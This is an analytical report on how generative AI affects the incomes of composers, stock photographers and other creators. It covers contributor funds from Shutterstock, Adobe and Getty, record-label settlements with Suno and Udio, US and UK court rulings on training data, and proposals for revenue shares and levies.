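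Many composers fear losing income to AI, but few surveys measure whether they have lost any. In a PRS for Music survey of more than 2,600 members, 76% said AI could harm their livelihoods, 7% more than in a similar survey in 2023 (Complete Music Update, 2026). In the survey for the GEMA and SACEM study, 71% feared that AI would deprive them of income. Members who were already worried may have been more likely to reply to either survey. The PRS for Music survey also leaves out session musicians who don't write music, because the organization represents songwriters, composers and publishers.

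The music software company Sonarworks and the magazine Sound On Sound surveyed more than 1,100 working producers, engineers, composers and other music creators. The questions were mainly about how they use and judge AI tools, so the answers provide little evidence about what clients pay.

Berklee's *BEATL x Adobe Present In Sync* (2026) provides more direct evidence of substitution. In its survey of more than 1,000 video creators, musicians, brand marketers and music supervisors, 32.7% had used generated music as the final audio in something they published. However, this figure includes people who did so only once, and the generated track may have replaced a free one or no music at all. The sample also seems to include an unusual number of musicians, since 92.2% of respondents put their own original music in videos.

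The *Uppbeat Creator Report 2026* (Interspace Music, 2026) found a very different result. Only 6.7% of the creators surveyed by Uppbeat, a platform that sells music and other material to video makers, accepted fully AI-generated content. Uppbeat has a commercial interest in that answer. The two results are compatible, because someone can dislike generated content in principle and still use a generated track when a deadline is close.

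### Missing evidence on fees

Library music has no public price record comparable to Pickerell's figures for stock photographs, and nobody seems to have published a reliable measure of how commission fees or library revenue have changed since music generators appeared. Private contracts set most commission fees. Subscription libraries don't have to publish what they pay per track, so a library could halve its offers without changing the price its customers see.

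Composers have trouble judging the market too. On a forum for library composers, Monkeyman99 asked in *Is composing library / production music still a profitable path going into 2026?* whether payouts had gone up or down, before deciding whether to return to the work. Monkeyman99 mentioned competition from a growing number of composers and from AI. If both are pushing fees down, a composer who gets a lower offer can't tell how much of the cut is due to AI.

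Some people in the business took the threat from AI seriously early on. One library executive interviewed for *Production Libraries Are Licensing to AI Companies* called AI "a threat to our existing business lines", but also a huge opportunity. Henry Phipps, a film composer interviewed for the same article, left a full-time job writing for a library to try working for an AI music start-up after considering where the technology was heading. By the time of the interview, he was writing for libraries again.

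## What AI developers have paid creators

Training-data licensing means that an AI developer pays for the right to train a model on existing works. It could give creators a new source of income as generated content reduces their sales, but the payments so far have been far too small to make up for the loss. In May 2023, a photographer with a middling portfolio received about $15 from Shutterstock's fund, covering roughly six months.

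### How contributor funds divide the money

In 2021, Shutterstock began selling datasets of pictures, videos, 3D models and music, along with their keywords and descriptions. Contributors share an average of 20% of what customers pay, which Shutterstock divides according to how much of each person's content is in the datasets it sold. A picture that no one has ever licensed can therefore earn as much from these sales as a bestseller.

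Shutterstock includes contributors' work in its datasets by default. Contributors have been able to opt out since January 2023, but only from future datasets. In June 2023, Shutterstock also began accepting pictures for datasets alone, including some that it would not have sold as ordinary stock. Contributors can now earn money from these rejected pictures, but the money is divided among more pictures unless customers pay more for larger datasets.

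Adobe trained its Firefly generator partly on Adobe Stock and pays contributors a yearly bonus. The first bonus depended on all the images a contributor had ever had approved and, more heavily, on their licence sales over the previous 12 months, according to Adobe (2023). The fourth, in September 2026, covered content that Adobe considered for training in the year to June 2 and licences sold that year. Adobe pays the bonus at its own discretion, gives no formula and offers no opt-out. Adobe (2024) says contributors' regular licensing income already covers Firefly training.

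Adobe's bonus depends on licence sales, so it would fall along with a photographer's royalties if buyers started using Firefly instead of licensing the photographer's pictures. Adobe said in 2023 that it planned to count only newly approved images in later years. Under that rule, photographers who stopped uploading would get nothing more for the older pictures that had helped train the model.

Getty promises contributors a share of the money from its own generator for as long as it sells the product. It has said it divides this money partly by the number of files and partly by each contributor's ordinary licensing income. According to AIwire (2025), the generator's training data comes from a library of about 200 million images. If the generator earned $10 million a year and Getty passed on 20%, contributors would share $2 million, or an average of one cent per image.

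Getty launched its generator in September 2023. More than a year later, Alex (2024), a stock photographer who blogs about the business, complained that Getty had still paid nothing. A reader later replied that Getty had now paid "just pennies".

### What a typical contributor received

The best figures come from Robert Kneschke, who asked 58 other photographers what Shutterstock's fund had paid them in May 2023. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023) gives the results. The payments in the last column are calculated from those results.

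| Photographer | Images | Paid per image | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median portfolio and median rate | 2,112 | $0.0069 | $14.57 |
| Mean portfolio and mean rate | 6,343 | $0.0078 | $49.48 |
| Highest rate in the survey | 1,480 | $0.0378 | $55.94 |

The fund was due to pay every six months, so the first photographer could expect about $29 a year. Based on Pickerell's estimates, Shutterstock paid ordinary royalties of about 52 cents per item in 2019, or roughly $1,100 for a portfolio of this size. Shutterstock's downloads fell by about a fifth in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If the photographer's royalties fell by a fifth, the loss would be about $220 a year, and the fund would replace about 13% of it. These figures come from different years, but they would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion that the fund would replace only a small part of the loss.

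Kneschke also estimated that Shutterstock had paid out a total of $4.24 million, by multiplying the median rate by the 615 million images in its library. That estimate is much weaker, because a total should be calculated from an average weighted by portfolio size, not from a median, and many of the images may not have been in any dataset. Shutterstock has said that the fund paid hundreds of thousands of artists, but that doesn't show how much they received.

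Nobody seems to have done a similar survey of Adobe's bonus. In a forum exchange with yamato713108855 (2025), daniellei4510, who submits only generated images, reported a bonus of $19.01 that year, nothing the year before, and about $4 in the first year, though that payment may have been for something else. Adobe lowers the minimum payout from $25 to $1 for three months for people who receive a bonus, which suggests that many bonuses are small.

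### Shutterstock's revenue from AI developers

Shutterstock earned $104 million in one year from licensing content to AI developers and expected $250 million by 2027, according to CEPIC. CEPIC's article gives the year as 2024 in one passage and 2023 in another. 2023 is almost certainly right, because the press was already reporting the figure in June 2024.

At the 20% rate, contributors would receive $20.8 million from $104 million in revenue. That is more than twice what Kneschke's estimate implies for a year, perhaps because revenue was growing and the fund pays in arrears. But Pickerell counted more than a million contributors in 2020, so the average would be about $21 each. With revenue of $250 million, it would be $50.

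Shutterstock reports its training-data revenue within a segment called Data, Distribution, and Services, which also includes production services and advertising on Giphy, its library of short looping animations. The segment's revenue fell by 76% to $15.8 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer. The 2025 figures below are calculated from the changes the company reported.

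| Quarter | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $39.7 million | $21.0 million | −47% |
| Second | $67.2 million | $56.1 million | −16% |
| Third | about $66 million | $15.8 million | −76% |
| Nine months | about $173 million | $92.9 million | −46% |

One quarter's revenue is a poor guide to demand for training data, because Shutterstock records the revenue when it delivers the data. If a customer agrees to pay $30 million for three equal deliveries and two fall in the same quarter, Shutterstock records $20 million in that quarter and perhaps nothing in the next, even though it still has the customer. The nine-month fall of 46% is a better guide, although a few large deliveries could still explain much of it.

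The projection for 2027 now looks doubtful. Meeting it would require an average of $62.5 million a quarter from AI licensing alone, and the whole segment earned less than that in each of the first three quarters of 2026. In April, Shutterstock still described "a robust pipeline of major opportunities".

In the CEPIC article, Paul Melcher asks how long developers will keep buying data once they have trained their models. Some contracts run for years. OpenAI signed a six-year agreement in July 2023 for access to Shutterstock's pictures, videos and music, according to PhotographyTalk. Developers also need new kinds of data as they build new kinds of models. But a developer that already has a copy of a picture library has less reason to pay for it again.

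In the first nine months of 2026, Shutterstock's content revenue was about $95 million lower than a year earlier. The timing was bad for contributors because revenue in the segment that was supposed to make up for such losses also fell, by about $80 million.

### Record companies, Suno and Udio

The three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued the music generators Suno and Udio in June 2024 for training on their recordings without permission. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both generators the next month. At the end of 2025, Universal and Sony were still suing Suno.

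The settlements came with licences for new versions of the products. Universal and Udio planned a subscription service whose users could make and share music inside the service but not take it elsewhere. This limits how many generated songs reach Spotify or Deezer, where they would take money from the royalty pool. Warner's looser agreement with Suno still let paying users download songs, up to a monthly limit.

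Warner said that its artists and songwriters would decide whether Suno could use their names, likenesses, voices and compositions in new generated music. Universal said that artists who took part in Udio's service would be paid both for training and for what users made with it. Warner's announcement did not clearly promise artists the broader right to keep their recordings out of the training data.

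None of the companies published the sums or the rates artists would receive. The Music Artists Coalition, which lobbies for performers, responded to Universal's settlement by calling for fair pay and openness about the terms. The record company receives the money first, and each artist's contract determines the artist's share. Many artists have not yet paid off their advances, so the company may credit their share against that debt instead of paying them.

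Some musicians may get nothing. Session players who took a flat fee and composers who sold their tracks outright to a music library usually have no claim on later licence income. The library can then license those composers' tracks to an AI developer. Independent musicians have no record company to negotiate for them, and some filed their own lawsuits against Suno and Udio in 2025.

### Photographers whose pictures entered a dataset

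The contributors who react most strongly to having their work used for AI training may be the ones a library most needs to keep. Peukert and co-authors report in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024) that photographers with work in Unsplash's 2020 release of 25,000 pictures uploaded less and left more often than others. The reaction was stronger among professional and successful photographers than among amateurs, and the variety and novelty of what the affected photographers uploaded also changed.

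These photographers received no money for the use of their pictures, so the study can't show whether a payment would have kept them, or how large a payment they would have needed. Less than a cent per picture seems unlikely to persuade a professional who objects to AI training.

The comparison is also somewhat uncertain because the 25,000 pictures were mostly of nature and the release came during the first summer of the pandemic. If travel restrictions affected nature photographers more than others, part of the drop in uploads was unrelated to AI.

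If the finding applies to paid libraries, a library that sells training data earns licence fees from its existing pictures but gets fewer good new ones, which leaves it with less to sell to picture buyers and AI developers.

### Market harm in US copyright law

Whether developers have to pay depends partly on the courts. US law allows people to use copyrighted work without permission if the use is fair. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for the original.

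AI companies, including OpenAI, argue that generated works are not substitutes for the works used in training, as Goldberg and Lam note. Copyright owners reply that a generator can harm their market by flooding it with cheap alternatives, even if it never reproduces a recognisable work. Lawyers call this market dilution. Owners also argue that unlicensed training deprives them of the fee a developer would otherwise pay.

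Two federal judges in California disagreed about market dilution in June 2025, in rulings two days apart on cases about books. William Alsup, ruling on a lawsuit against Anthropic, held that training on the books was fair use. He compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce a lot of competing books.

In a case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison to teaching children, saying it is nothing like building a product that lets one person produce countless competing works. He expected market dilution to defeat the fair use defence in many cases, but ruled for Meta because the 13 authors had presented no meaningful evidence of it. Neither judge accepted the argument about lost training fees, which is circular because developers owe a fee only if training without permission is unlawful.

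Goldberg and Lam found that sales of human-made images fell by about a third, which is the kind of evidence Meta's opponents lacked. They write that the finding gives "some validity" to creators' concerns about the value of original works and may support some compensation for people whose work trained the models. They do not calculate whether society would be better off.

A court might still find the study less useful than it looks, because it measures sales of newly published images, while a copyright case concerns the older works that the developer copied. The study also shows a loss for human creators as a group, but a photographer who sues has to show harm to the market for their own work.

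The hardest problem is that a generator trained entirely on licensed and public-domain images, without the plaintiff's pictures, might have taken just as many sales. In that case, the harm comes from image generation in general and not from the unlicensed copying. Chhabria's approach is more favourable to creators on this point because it considers the flood of competing works that the copying as a whole makes possible. Goldberg and Lam's study has no data on which generators made the images or what those generators were trained on.

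### Getty's cases against Stability AI

Getty has sued Stability AI, which developed the image generator Stable Diffusion, in both Britain and the United States. In the British case, which doesn't depend on market harm, Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the model itself was an unlawful copy of Getty's pictures and that Stability had imported it into Britain.

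The High Court rejected that argument in November 2025 because the model does not store the pictures. Getty won only a limited trade mark claim, over generated images that carried its watermark. The court held Stability responsible for the infringement, not the people who wrote the prompts (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*).

Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the copyright question to the Court of Appeal a year later. If Getty wins, developers could face claims in Britain over models they trained abroad. The appeal can't settle whether training in Britain requires a licence, because Getty is no longer making that claim.

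The American case could test the market dilution argument on pictures. It concerns about 12 million images that Getty says Stability copied, and the two sides were still exchanging evidence in the summer of 2026, according to Schrader. Getty already sells the right to train on its pictures, but under the two California judges' reasoning, a lost training fee would not count as harm. Getty would have a stronger argument if it showed that generated images had taken sales from its library. However, its bankruptcy filing called the trends at iStock "manageable", which Stability could quote to argue that the harm was small.

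Photographers may get little even if Getty wins. Any damages would go to Getty, and the contributors' share would depend on their contracts and on what the bankruptcy court allows.

### One-off payments, revenue shares and levies

The largest one-off payment so far is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers, to which a court gave final approval in July 2026. It pays about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, before lawyers' fees, and many authors have to split that with a publisher. Anthropic was paying for having downloaded pirated copies. Judge Alsup had already ruled that the training itself was lawful, so the settlement doesn't set a price for training data. The payment per book is therefore not really comparable with the median payment per image from Shutterstock's fund, though it is more than 400,000 times as large.

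A one-off payment is certain and doesn't depend on whether the model succeeds, but it compensates poorly for a recurring loss. If an author loses $1,000 a year to generated books, a $3,000 payment would cover three years of losses.

A revenue share pays creators for as long as the product sells, but generated content is so cheap that there is little revenue to share. In 2024, the German collecting society GEMA proposed that music generators pay creators 30% of their net income. Suppose an image generator paid creators that share of its sales. A buyer who made 20 small pictures with Nano Banana 2.1 instead of licensing one from a stock library would spend about 67 cents, and creators would get 20 cents of that. The photographer would have earned about $1 from the licence. The 20 cents would also be split among everyone whose work was in the training data, so the photographer who lost the sale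 would get almost none of it.

Revenue shares work better for creators when generated content expands the market, because creators then earn from sales they would never have made themselves. But price competition between developers can reduce those earnings. If the price of a generated picture halves and people don't generate more of them, creators' income from the revenue share halves too.

Gould (2026) points out in *Why is the world’s largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* that private agreements mostly benefit large companies with large catalogues. In surveys by DACS, a British copyright society for visual artists, 96% of artists had not given permission for AI training, and nearly two thirds didn't know whether developers had used their work. Gould suggests that societies like DACS negotiate blanket licences for all their members. That would help illustrators who have too little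 bargaining power to negotiate alone, but developers would still have to agree to pay.

Many European countries impose a compulsory levy for private copying, a small charge included in the price of a phone or storage device, which collecting societies pass on to creators. In 2023, the legal scholar Martin Senftleben proposed that AI companies pay a similar levy on generated content that can replace human work. An Indian government committee went further in December 2025, proposing that creators have no right to refuse the use of their work for training. Developers could train on any work they could lawfully access, in return for a royalty on their revenue at a rate set by the government.

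With a levy, nobody has to prove which works a developer used or which sales an artist lost. A levy can also raise more than a contributor fund because it can apply to a company's whole revenue. A 1% levy on AI companies with $10 billion in combined revenue would raise $100 million, or $100 each for a million creators. Replacing the $220 a year that the Shutterstock photographer lost in the earlier example would require a rate of 2.2%, or more if musicians, writers and illustrators also claimed a share.

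Dividing the money would be harder than collecting it. If societies based payments on past royalties, most of the money would go to established artists, and beginners who never got their first commission would receive nothing. Equal payments would give a full-time illustrator the same amount as someone who uploads a few holiday pictures. Payment per file would reward mass uploading, and anyone with a generator could produce thousands of files for a few cents each. Adobe has already paid its bonus to at least one contributor who submits only generated images.
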